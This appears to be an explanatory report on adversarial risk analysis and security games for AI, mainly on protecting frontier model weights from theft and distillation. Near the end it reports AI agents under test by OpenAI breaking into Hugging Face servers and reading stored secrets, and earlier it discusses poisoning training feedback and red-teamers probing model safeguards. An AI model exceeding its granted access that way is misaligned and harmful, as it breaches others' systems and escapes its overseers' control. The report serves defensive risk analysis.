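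Others have questioned whether probabilities of this kind have a sound foundation. Theorists commonly define a person's probability for an event by the bets she would accept on it. This works for rain, because a bet doesn't affect the weather. But a bet on the thief's choice may change what the laboratory wants him to do, and so change how it guards its systems and what he does in response. Mariotti (1995) argued in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality* that two widely accepted axioms of Bayesian decision theory conflict with elementary principles of game theory. Aumann and Dreze (2005) agreed in *Assessing Strategic Risk* that the standard construction fails for an adversary's choices, but found another that works, with its own axioms. A defender can therefore have coherent probabilities for what an attacker will do, though coherence doesn't make them accurate.

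### Security games for AI oversight

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed using Stackelberg security games for three decisions in AI development. One is which training feedback to audit. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and someone who corrupts 1% to 5% of these judgements can noticeably change how a model behaves. A developer who can check only some judgements would commit to a random auditing policy that accounts for how much harm each corrupted judgement could do.

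The second decision is how to divide reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law when testing a model before release. Errors in medicine may be rarer than errors in coding but do more harm, so the fields have different payoffs. The reviewers would look for failures in their assigned fields, for example by trying to get around the model's safeguards. The third decision is which model to use for each task when a company has several that differ in cost and reliability. An attacker might look for tasks the company has given to a weaker model.

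In all three cases the attacker observes at least part of the defender's policy and picks the target that suits him best. Kim and colleagues accept that he will rarely see the whole policy, but they defend the assumption as conservative, arguing that a policy that holds up when some of it leaks is likely to hold up under milder conditions. This is true in a zero-sum game, but it can fail in other games, as in the invented laboratory. The 79% schedule works by steering a thief who has seen it towards the weights. A thief who hasn't seen it may target the code, and the expected loss is then 31.6, more than the worst-case schedule would allow.

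The proposal also uses the attacker to represent failures that nobody intends, such as a model's errors on unfamiliar tasks. Unlike an attacker, these failures do not shift to wherever there are fewest reviewers. Golany and colleagues found that the best division of resources against chance differs from the best division against an adversary, so a developer who treated ordinary errors as attacks could send reviewers to the wrong places.

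Kim and colleagues did not solve any of the three games, run experiments or compare their proposal with existing ways of assigning auditors or reviewers. The success of airport patrols is limited evidence that the proposal would work, because an airport has a fixed list of places to guard, whereas the tasks people give an AI model are open-ended and its failures can be hard to notice. Kim and colleagues name several obstacles for developers, including estimating how much harm each corrupted judgement does, learning the risks of each model while it is already in use, and inferring attackers' behaviour from limited records of attempts to defeat safeguards.

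## Where do estimates of an attacker's aims and beliefs come from?

Game-theoretic models and ARA both need figures for what an attacker wants, can do and expects the defender to do. The examples so far used invented figures, but a real laboratory has to find its own. Figures for one kind of attacker are of little use for another. The table outlines how four kinds differ.

| | Intelligence service | Criminal group | Insider | Lone amateur |
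|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Capability for its own government, or knowledge of a rival's | Money | Money, revenge, ideology or escape from blackmail | Status, curiosity or a grudge |
| Resources | Large budget and staff, years if necessary | Whatever the expected profit will pay for | Little money, but existing access | Savings and spare time |
| Skill | High in most fields | High in the few methods it repeats | Knows the systems, perhaps not how to attack them | Low, unless a model supplies it |
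| Beliefs about the defence | From long reconnaissance, perhaps an informant | From trial and error and bought tips | From daily experience of part of it | From public information and a few attempts |
| Tolerance of being caught | High for staff who stay at home, though exposure has a diplomatic cost | Depends on where the members live | Usually low | Hard to tell, since he may not have thought about it |
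| Alternatives | Other routes, other laboratories, its own research | Other victims | Selling something less well guarded, or doing nothing | An open-weight model, or giving up |

Incident records are most useful for estimating resources. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compiled past attackers' spending at 2026 prices. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. A defender who planned for that typical budget would leave out the attacks of September 11, which cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, which cost about $69 million.

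There is less data on how long attackers take. Only 272 of 1,360 cases in an American terrorism dataset had usable dates. A quarter of those plots took 20 days or less to prepare, and another quarter took more than 285 days. The security company Mandiant found that the median computer intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, but that figure excludes the attacker's preparation before the break-in. Such records also omit attackers nobody noticed, who are probably among the most skilled.

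Red teams, testers who play the attacker, can show what someone with a given level of skill could achieve, but the result depends on the team's budget. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could process more text, so a low-budget test can underestimate a well-funded attacker. Because red teams are paid to attack, their results don't show whether a real person with the same skills would attack, or what would deter them.

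Analysts estimate an attacker's aims from threat intelligence, meaning reports from companies and agencies that track attackers. They infer what a group wants from what it took and from whom. This is weak evidence if the group had little choice. If criminals stole passwords by phishing because no other method was easy, analysts can't tell from the record what they will do when a second method becomes easy. *Beware the Soothsayer*, a study of models that predict attackers' choices, proposes a related measure, the "exposed attack surface", which depends on how much choice attackers had in the situations recorded in a model's training data.

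There is some evidence on attackers' tolerance of risk. According to *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, terrorists of many ideologies weigh security and risk continuously and rationally. In an experiment described in *Behavioral validation for a game theoretic model* (2025), participants were less likely to attack a target with a large reward and a low chance of success than one with a small reward and a high chance. Those who described themselves as risk-takers attacked more often. A defender should therefore vary the fear of failure among her simulated attackers, but she can't estimate how strong that fear is from the experiment, because its participants didn't risk prison.

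An attacker's beliefs about the defence are the hardest to observe. An employee of ten years may know exactly which logs anyone reads. An outsider reveals his beliefs mainly through what he tests, and a careful outsider tests little, so defenders have little evidence of what he believes.

### Structured expert judgement

When defenders don't have enough records, they ask experts. Structured expert judgement is a family of procedures for doing this in a way that others can check. The analyst writes questions precise enough to have a right answer, the experts answer separately, usually with a range as well as a best guess, and the analyst combines their answers by a rule chosen beforehand. SaferAI's Delphi study of cybercrime is one example. In Roger Cooke's classical method, the analyst also asks questions whose answers she already knows. Experts get more weight if their 90% ranges contain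 the truth about nine times in ten and are narrow enough to be informative. Such questions are easy to write about ransomware payments but very hard to write about an intelligence service's intentions, so a high score may reflect knowledge that doesn't help an expert estimate those intentions.

Analysts cannot survey a terrorist cell about its values, so they use people who have studied it as proxies. In *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, John and Rosoff (2014) tested models built this way in two studies of political non-profits that practise civil disobedience. These groups explain their motives in public, so they are much easier to study than most attackers.

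Experts may also find it easier to rank attacks than to put numbers on an attacker's priorities. *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (Wang and Bier, 2013) derives the numbers from the rankings. Suppose that attack A scores 0.9 for gain and 0.2 for safety from arrest, while B scores 0.4 and 0.8. An attacker who puts weight w on gain and 1 − w on safety prefers A if w is above about 0.55. If seven out of ten experts think the attacker would rank A first, the analyst needs a distribution for w that gives probability 0.7 to values above 0.55. Many distributions do, so one version of the method uses the one closest to a starting distribution that the analyst supplies. The result preserves the experts' disagreement instead of pushing them towards a consensus, but it depends on the starting distribution.

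### Does it help to ask in parts?

Experts often estimate the probability of an attack directly. *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks* (Levine, 2012) instead derives it from uncertainty about how the attacker weighs one aim against another. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues) argues more generally for using ARA to break such estimates into smaller questions. Smaller questions are easier to answer, the analyst can put each one to the right specialist, and the experts have to state assumptions that would be hidden in a single number. Questions involving an adversary are common, making up nearly 30% of those in a forecasting study the paper cites. One example was whether Syria would use chemical or biological weapons before January 2013.

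In their simplest example, the attacker loses his costs if an attack fails and makes a profit if it succeeds. At some probability of success, u, attacking is just worthwhile to him. If he cares only about expected profit, u is the cost of the attack divided by the benefit of success. He attacks if π_d, his own estimate of his chances against defence d, is higher than u, so

p(attack | d) = Pr(u < π_d)

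The experts think u is probably low, with an average of one third. They put the attacker's estimate of his chance of success between 0.5 and 1 without the defence and between 0.1 and 0.4 with it. The defence then lowers the probability of an attack from 0.92 to 0.43. If every value of u from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the probability would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. Experts who disagreed about u could therefore disagree about how likely an attack is and still agree that the defence deters about half of the possible attackers.

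Ríos Insua and colleagues also report that forecasts made in parts have a variance about 2,500 times smaller than direct ones, but this comparison does not test accuracy. For the direct method, they use the variance of the answers an expert might give if she knew almost nothing. For ARA, they keep the distributions for the attacker fixed and repeat the simulation, so the variance is only the random error of a simulation with 10,000 draws. It is about 0.000022, which matches the standard formula p(1 − p)/10,000 for a probability of two thirds. Using a million draws would make it a hundred times smaller without adding any information about attackers.

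The paper left validation to later behavioural experiments. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with that paper, uses such experiments to illustrate a revised method. The researchers still ask about the attacker's problem in parts, but recombine the answers with a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people choose between options. These experiments bear directly on the claim, though they come from developers of the method.

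Research on other kinds of estimates gives mixed support for breaking an estimate into components. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating components and multiplying them. Direct estimates of the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, and estimates from components by a factor of 1.9. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, however, using components increased the average error from a factor of 4.9 to 47. Using components reduced the error in five of the six problems with very large answers and increased it in three of the four with smaller ones. One danger is that errors in the same direction compound. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. ARA compares quantities as well as multiplying them, so these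 results apply only indirectly. But an analyst who overestimates both how much a thief wants the weights and how likely the thief thinks he is to succeed also makes two errors in the same direction.

Breaking an estimate into parts may not correct overconfidence either. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students estimated how long projects would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimated distributions, whether they had estimated the whole project or its subtasks. An ARA simulation with ranges this narrow would leave out many plausible attackers.

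ARA also asks the defender to put herself in the attacker's place, and people seem to be bad at this. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked naval postgraduates and undergraduates to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by imagining themselves in each party's position. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups acted out the conflicts instead, 60% of their forecasts were right. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tested forecasts of eight conflicts, including a pay dispute, a company takeover and a quarrel between Iraq and Syria over water. Game theorists were right 31% of the time, as were students using their own judgement, while students who acted out the roles were right 62% of the time.

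None of these people built an ARA model, and the conflicts were mostly open disputes, not secret attacks. Still, the results suggest that a defender should be wary of a forecast based on one analyst imagining what a thief wants. The defender could have two teams play out the attack and the response over several rounds, and use the attacking team's actions as one source for her distributions.

### Describing attackers before testing a model

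AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague. Zhang examined how twelve developers' safety policies describe people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other developers referred only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. So two companies can appear to measure the same risk while testing for different attackers.

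Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes. Five have five tiers and one has four, making 29 in all.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing apps | Redefines what people think models can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more with formal knowledge management |
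| Operational infrastructure (four tiers) | Publicly available resources | Large facilities in sustained operation |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

A developer would choose a tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute before designing a test. One worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has access to a university laboratory and several months, but little money. Since he already has the knowledge, Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps real experts plan, not whether it can teach novices. The other example is a criminal group of five with money and technical skill but limited knowledge of its targets. For this group, the test should measure whether the model speeds up research on a victim.

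Developers would publish these attacker profiles in their safety policies and explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them. An independent body would audit both and date the profiles in a public registry before the results are known. Medicine and economics use similar commitments to prevent selective reporting. Registration would stop a developer from seeing the results and then deciding that the only attacker who matters is one the model didn't help, though the developer could still choose a convenient attacker at the start.

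The tiers may be hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer AI apps, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but places the researcher in the second, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang also places the criminals, who rent their infrastructure, in the tier for attackers who own and control it. If these worked examples are open to dispute, two auditors may well classify the same attacker differently.

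The main gap for ARA is that all six attributes are capacities. They help a defender estimate an attacker's costs and chances of success, but not the attacker's aims, beliefs about the defence, fear of arrest or alternatives. Two researchers with the same profile could react in opposite ways to an identity check. The scheme also allows 12,500 combinations of tiers but includes no probabilities for them.

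### Ways to misjudge an attacker

Defenders commonly make the mistake of assuming that an attacker shares their beliefs and aims. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest that a defender who thinks the attacker has information like hers can centre her distribution for his beliefs on her own estimate. This goes wrong when she knows something he doesn't. Suppose that hidden monitoring has cut an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, and that every value of u is equally likely. If she assumes that he also thinks his chance is 0.1, she forecasts an attack with probability 0.1. If he doesn't know about the monitoring, the right forecast is 0.5. She can make the same mistake about aims. A company that values its newest model for the revenue it earns may overlook a thief who would be satisfied with last year's model.

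Attackers may also hide their intentions. Suppose that a defender gives a group a 20% chance of planning a theft. She monitors forums for talk about her company, which she expects from 60% of groups that are planning a theft and 10% of those that are not. If she finds such talk, her probability rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%, and if she finds none, it falls to 10%. Now suppose that groups planning a theft learn about the monitoring and talk about the company no more than other groups do. Finding no talk should then leave her probability at 20%, but if she doesn't know this, she will still lower it to 10%. Attackers can also feign intent, for example by discussing one target so that she moves her guards away from another.

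When attacks are rare, the forecast depends heavily on the α values the defender chose before looking at the record. Suppose a laboratory has had no known theft in ten years. With α = 1 for both theft and no theft, the formula given earlier for forecasting from an attacker's record gives a probability of theft next year of 1/12, or 8.3%. With α = 0.1 for theft and 0.9 for no theft, it gives 0.1/11, or 0.9%. A defence that costs 3 units and reliably prevents a loss of 100 is worth buying if the probability of theft exceeds 3%, so it is worth buying under the first forecast but not the second. The record can't settle which forecast is right, because even a yearly probability of 26% would produce ten years without a theft about one time in twenty. The record also omits thefts that nobody discovered.

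### Does the decision survive a different attacker?

A defender who can't remove these uncertainties can check whether they affect her choice. The simplest check is sensitivity analysis, in which she changes her assumptions and solves the problem again. *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this for an organisation planning a trip. A safe route costs 100,000. A dangerous route costs nothing extra, or 50,000 with protection, but someone may attack.

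With one assumed set of figures for the attacker's gains and beliefs, the game-theoretic solution was the safe route. When the researchers drew those figures at random from wide ranges 1,000 times, the protected route was best in 45% of cases, the safe route in 31% and the unprotected route in 24%. Under ARA, which averages over the same ranges, the probability of an attack on the protected route was 0.41, and that route was the recommended choice. The recommendation stayed the same when the researchers varied the shapes of the distributions 100 times.

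However, they kept the ranges fixed, so no simulated attacker could gain more than 50,000. On the chapter's figures, the protected route is better only if the probability of an attack on it is below about 62%. Suppose the defender has overlooked an attacker with a political motive who would always attack. If she adds him to a mixture of attacker types, she should switch to the safe route once she gives him a probability above about 36%. The mixture shows that her choice depends on this probability, but she may have no evidence to distinguish 30% from 40%.

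She could use a set of priors, meaning every probability distribution she considers reasonable, instead of choosing a single number. If she allows the political attacker any probability from 0 to 30%, the protected route is best under every distribution in the set. If she allows up to 50%, different distributions favour different routes, so the set gives no recommendation. The result therefore depends on the upper limit she chooses, which is also a judgement.

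A set of possible aims can leave the same gap. *Adversarial risk analysis under partial information* (Roponen, Ríos Insua and Salo, 2020) develops methods for a defender who knows only part of what the attacker wants, and applies them to protecting a military supply company from an enemy who uses drones to find artillery targets. One method, dominance, rules out any attack that is worse for the attacker than some other attack under every aim he might have. But in the ranking example, a defender who knows only that the attacker cares more about gain than safety can't rule out either attack, because the attacker prefers B if his weight on gain is between 0.50 and 0.55, and A if it is higher.

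Worst-case rules always give an answer, but the answer can depend on the rule. On the chapter's scale, the safe route has an expected utility of −20.1, while the protected route has −4.5 if nobody attacks and −29.7 if someone does. Leaving the unprotected route aside, a defender who wants the best worst case takes the safe route. A defender who follows the minimum-regret rule compares the most she could lose by choosing wrongly, which is 9.6 with the protected route and 15.6 with the safe one, so she takes the protected route. Ríos Insua and colleagues recommend minimum regret, or a similar rule, when the ARA answer is unstable and no more information is available, and they advise the analyst to report that the result is not robust.

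If she can still gather information, she can at least use the model to calculate how much it is worth. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the attacker is the political one, and would take the safe route if she learned nothing more. If she knew for certain which kind of attacker she faced, she could take the protected route whenever he was not the political one. With the chapter's figures for her attitude to risk, she should pay up to about 5,800 for that knowledge, and less for an intelligence report that might be wrong.

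## How much protection should model weights have?

Guidance on protecting model weights is unusually detailed, and most of it is based on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security, interviewed about thirty specialists from government, security companies and AI laboratories. It identified 38 attack vectors in nine groups. Attackers may exploit software flaws, steal credentials, go through a supplier, enter a building, or bribe or blackmail an employee. They have used the vast majority of the 38 methods in real attacks, and spending on defenses against one method does little to stop the others.

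### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

RAND divides attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, where each category has all the abilities of the ones below it. Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes what it would take to stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard security products, multi-factor login, basic access control |
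| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive activity, outside testing |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not easily copy them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
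| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight layers |

The leading institutions can each carry out more than 100 operations a year in the second-highest category, OC4. The highest category, OC5, covers only the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states. An OC5 operation may have the equivalent of a thousand specialists working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

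RAND assigned security measures to levels by asking its experts to score each attack from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. It placed each measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack the measure counters, then made adjustments after further consultation. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three lower categories and above 1 for at least one of the two higher ones, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

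The scores are hard to use in ARA because each one combines the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's ability to exploit it, and his willingness to do so given the costs and risks. This mixes the attack forecast p(a | d) with the probability of success. The experts also assumed an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. A criminal group that never bribes anyone while stolen passwords still work may start to do so once they stop working, and a defender could not predict this from a low score for bribery. A defender using ARA would have to ask the experts about ability and willingness separately, and ask about willingness again for each security level.

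The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states. At SL3 they disagreed about details. At SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

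RAND deliberately doesn't say which level a given model needs. The levels link security measures to the attackers they should stop. A laboratory still has to estimate which attackers to expect, how much harm a theft would do, how much the measures would cost, and how much they would slow research. SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of convenience and productivity than the levels below it.

### Promises, law and practice in late 2026

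Most of what laboratories do to protect model weights is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

Anthropic's policy shows how such a promise can change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally set out which security measures a model would need at each level of capability, and promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. In May 2025 Anthropic reduced the range of attackers that its standard for more dangerous models had to cover. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, but did not itself change what the defences could do.

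In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that kept such commitments alone would fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that Anthropic's own security must now protect against insiders, while SL4 has become a recommendation for the whole industry. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

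In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes its measures against misuse and cyberattack as extensive. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Neither the Act's standard of "adequate" security nor the code's minimum list of attackers requires a company to keep out an intelligence service.

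On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, says the newspaper's sources, two people familiar with the matter, put both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below SL3. All three rely on one newspaper and its anonymous sources. The difference between "at" and "below" matters for defending against insiders and organised criminals, because SL3 is the first level designed to stop them. On either account, neither laboratory is ready for a routine operation by a capable state.

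### What has anyone stolen?

By early December 2026, no leading laboratory had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen a complete set of its weights. However, RAND cites two leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. It considers at least one of them to have been among the leading models of its day, and the leak could not be undone.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft of model weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October, someone used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. 林's Chinese-language report *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) describes these incomplete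 models as weights, and adds that the company had first reported finding no unauthorised access to models or datasets. In a separate incident on 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) attributes the first breach to a well-known criminal group that is after money. 林 links the case to a trade in stolen access to language models. If so, the intruders may have wanted free computing more than model weights.

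In another incident, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. A laboratory's list of insiders therefore has to include the software it runs. Such agents fit none of the usual categories of attacker. They have no salary to lose and no fear of prison, so a defender can't forecast their behaviour from what deters employees.

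The short public record is weak evidence of how often states try to steal model weights. Several of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and such intruders usually go unnoticed for years.

### Distillation as an alternative to theft

An attacker may not need a model's weights to copy its capabilities. He can use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training his own model on the answers. RAND includes this among its 38 attack vectors. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

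This is an accusation by one government against its main rival's companies. If it is true, it shows that well-funded developers consider distillation worthwhile. It doesn't show that any of them would otherwise have stolen weights, or that an intelligence service would be satisfied with a distilled copy. The developers may also both distil models and steal weights. Still, anyone calculating the benefits of better security has to estimate how many of the thieves it stops will distil the model instead.

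Knowledge of how to build a model is another alternative to stealing weights. A later RAND report extends the five security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. These insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories.

### One decision, four methods

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. A laboratory can have weak, medium or strong security. An attacker values its weights at V, and the defender considers every value from 0 to 300 equally likely. Trying to steal them costs him 10 and succeeds with probability q, which is 0.4 under weak security, 0.2 under medium and 0.05 under strong. Distillation always works, gives him 15% of V and costs 2. He can choose one of these or do nothing, and he can see how good the security is. His expected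 gains are

theft: qV − 10

distillation: 0.15V − 2

nothing: 0

The defender loses 1,000 from a successful theft and 100 from distillation. Medium security costs 50. What is the most she should pay for strong security?

For the attacker, distillation is better than doing nothing if V is above 13.3. Theft is better than distillation if (q − 0.15)V is above 8, which means V above 32 under weak security and above 160 under medium security. Under strong security, q is less than 0.15, so theft is never better than distillation. The table gives the resulting attack forecast and the defender's expected loss, excluding the price of security.

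| Security | Theft | Distillation | Nothing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 89.3% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 363.6 |
| Medium | 46.7% | 48.9% | 4.4% | 142.2 |
| Strong | 0% | 95.6% | 4.4% | 95.6 |

Under medium security, for instance, the expected loss is 0.467 × 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.489 × 100 = 142.2. Strong security reduces it by a further 46.7, so a defender using ARA should pay up to 50 + 46.7, or about 97.

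Other methods use the same formula for the highest price,

50 + (loss under medium security − loss under strong security)

but forecast the attacker differently. All four prefer medium security to weak, so they disagree only about whether to go further.

| Method | Loss under medium | Loss under strong | Highest price for strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game with V fixed at 150 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
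| ARA | 142.2 | 95.6 | 97 |
| Attacker who does the most damage | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| PRA with attack rates fixed at their weak-security values | 184.9 | 50.9 | 184 |

The Stackelberg game has the lowest figure because it considers only the average attacker. Under medium security, theft is worth 20 to this attacker and distillation 20.5, so he distils. Strong security would not change his choice, so the analyst sees no reason to pay extra for it. But nearly half of the possible attackers value the weights at more than 160 and would steal them.

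An attacker who always chooses the most damaging option would steal the weights under medium security, for an expected loss of 200, and distil the model under strong security, for an expected loss of only 50. In the ARA forecast, however, 49% of attackers would distil under medium security and 4% would do nothing. A defender who plans for the most damaging attack therefore overestimates the loss under medium security, and the price she would pay for strong security is 53 too high.

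The PRA analyst overvalues the change from medium to strong security by 87 because she makes two errors. First, she assumes that 89.3% of attackers try to steal the weights whatever the security is, so she credits the change with preventing 134 in theft losses. Medium security has already deterred many thieves, and only 93.3 remains to be prevented. Second, she assumes that distillation stays at 6.2%, when it rises from 48.9% to 95.6% and costs the defender another 46.7. She could reduce the total error by measuring the attack rates again once medium security is in place. The most she would pay for the change would then be 120, because she would have the right theft rate but would still miss the rise in distillation.

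If the game theorist gives V the same distribution, the problem becomes a Bayesian Stackelberg game, and its answer is also 97, by the equivalence explained earlier. The figure of 50 is therefore not due to game theory itself.

The disagreement affects the decision only if strong security costs between 50 and 184. At a price of 80, the analyst who assumes an average attacker stays with medium security and is 17 units worse off than with strong. At a price of 120, the PRA analyst who uses the original rates buys strong security and is 23 units worse off than with medium. These comparisons assume that the distribution for V is right, which favours ARA. If V could be anything up to 1,000, the most worth paying for strong security would be 134 instead of 97, and a defender who used the narrower range would wrongly reject it at 120.

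### How the alternative changes the answer

The four methods do not always rank in this order. If V ranges up to 330 instead of 300, the average attacker values the weights at 165 and steals them under medium security. The Stackelberg figure rises from 50 to 150, while the ARA figure rises only to about 102.

The order also changes if the attacker can't distil the model. Theft then only has to be better than doing nothing.

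| Method | Highest price with distillation | Highest price without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game with V fixed at 150 | 50 | 250 |
| ARA | 97 | 200 |
| Attacker who does the most damage | 150 | 200 |
| PRA with fixed attack rates | 184 | 187.5 |

Without distillation, strong security makes many attackers give up altogether. The PRA analyst misses this deterrent effect, so her figure is now lower than the ARA figure. The average attacker also gives up, and the Stackelberg figure goes from the lowest of the four to the highest.

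For a defender using ARA, strong security is worth about twice as much when the attacker has no alternative to stealing the weights. Outsiders can't query a model that a laboratory uses only internally, so they can't distil it, and its weights may deserve better protection than those of an equally dangerous model that is commercially available. But the attacker may be able to steal the know-how instead.

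Measures against distillation can also increase the expected loss. Suppose closing suspicious accounts raises the attacker's cost of distillation from 2 to 5. Under medium security, theft becomes the better option for anyone who values the weights at more than 100, and its share rises from 46.7% to 66.7%. The expected loss rises from 142.2 to 155.6. Under strong security, the same measure lowers the loss from 95.6 to 88.9. In this example, the laboratory should secure the weights before it makes distillation harder, even though it sees distillation more often than theft.

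### Can anyone keep out a leading state?

In 2024 RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the equipment did not yet exist, such as specialised hardware that could run a model for customers while keeping the weights sealed inside. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues for starting early because secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it instead cited RAND's assessment as a reason why it might be unable to meet its higher security requirements alone, according to *responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of its announcement.

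Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. Confidential computing, which protects weights inside the hardware while a model is running, came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 had already agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step, so its place on a 2026 list of priorities suggests slow progress. The top priority in the 2026 paper was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Some of the paper's researchers work for companies that could profit from other recommendations, such as more auditing and red-teaming, but they list no such interest in deterrence.

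The disagreement about SL5 matters less to the decision whether to go beyond SL3. A laboratory that can't stop a state's top-priority operations may still be able to stop its routine ones. The state would then have to use one of its few top-priority operations on the weights and give up whatever else that operation could have achieved. In the invented example, suppose better security leaves the chance of success at 0.2 but raises the cost of an attempt from 10 to more than 17. Theft is then worse than distillation for every attacker, and the expected loss falls from 142.2 to 95.6, the same as under strong security.

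Outsiders can't easily judge how much an attempt to steal model weights costs a state. RAND warns that the usual estimates include the full cost of developing an attack. A state that already has the tools pays only to use them again, which may be far less.

### Secrecy about defences

The example assumes that attackers know how good the security is. But SL4 includes keeping sensitive details of the security system secret, so attackers have to act on their estimate of their chance of success.

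Even a little uncertainty about a laboratory's security can deter theft. If the laboratory has medium security but attackers think there is at least a 16% chance that it is strong, they expect theft to succeed with a probability of no more than about 0.177, which makes distillation at least as good for all of them. The laboratory then gets the benefit of strong security for the price of medium, as long as attackers don't learn the truth from an employee or a newspaper. After the *Financial Times* report, attackers have less reason to suspect that OpenAI or Anthropic is better protected than it looks.

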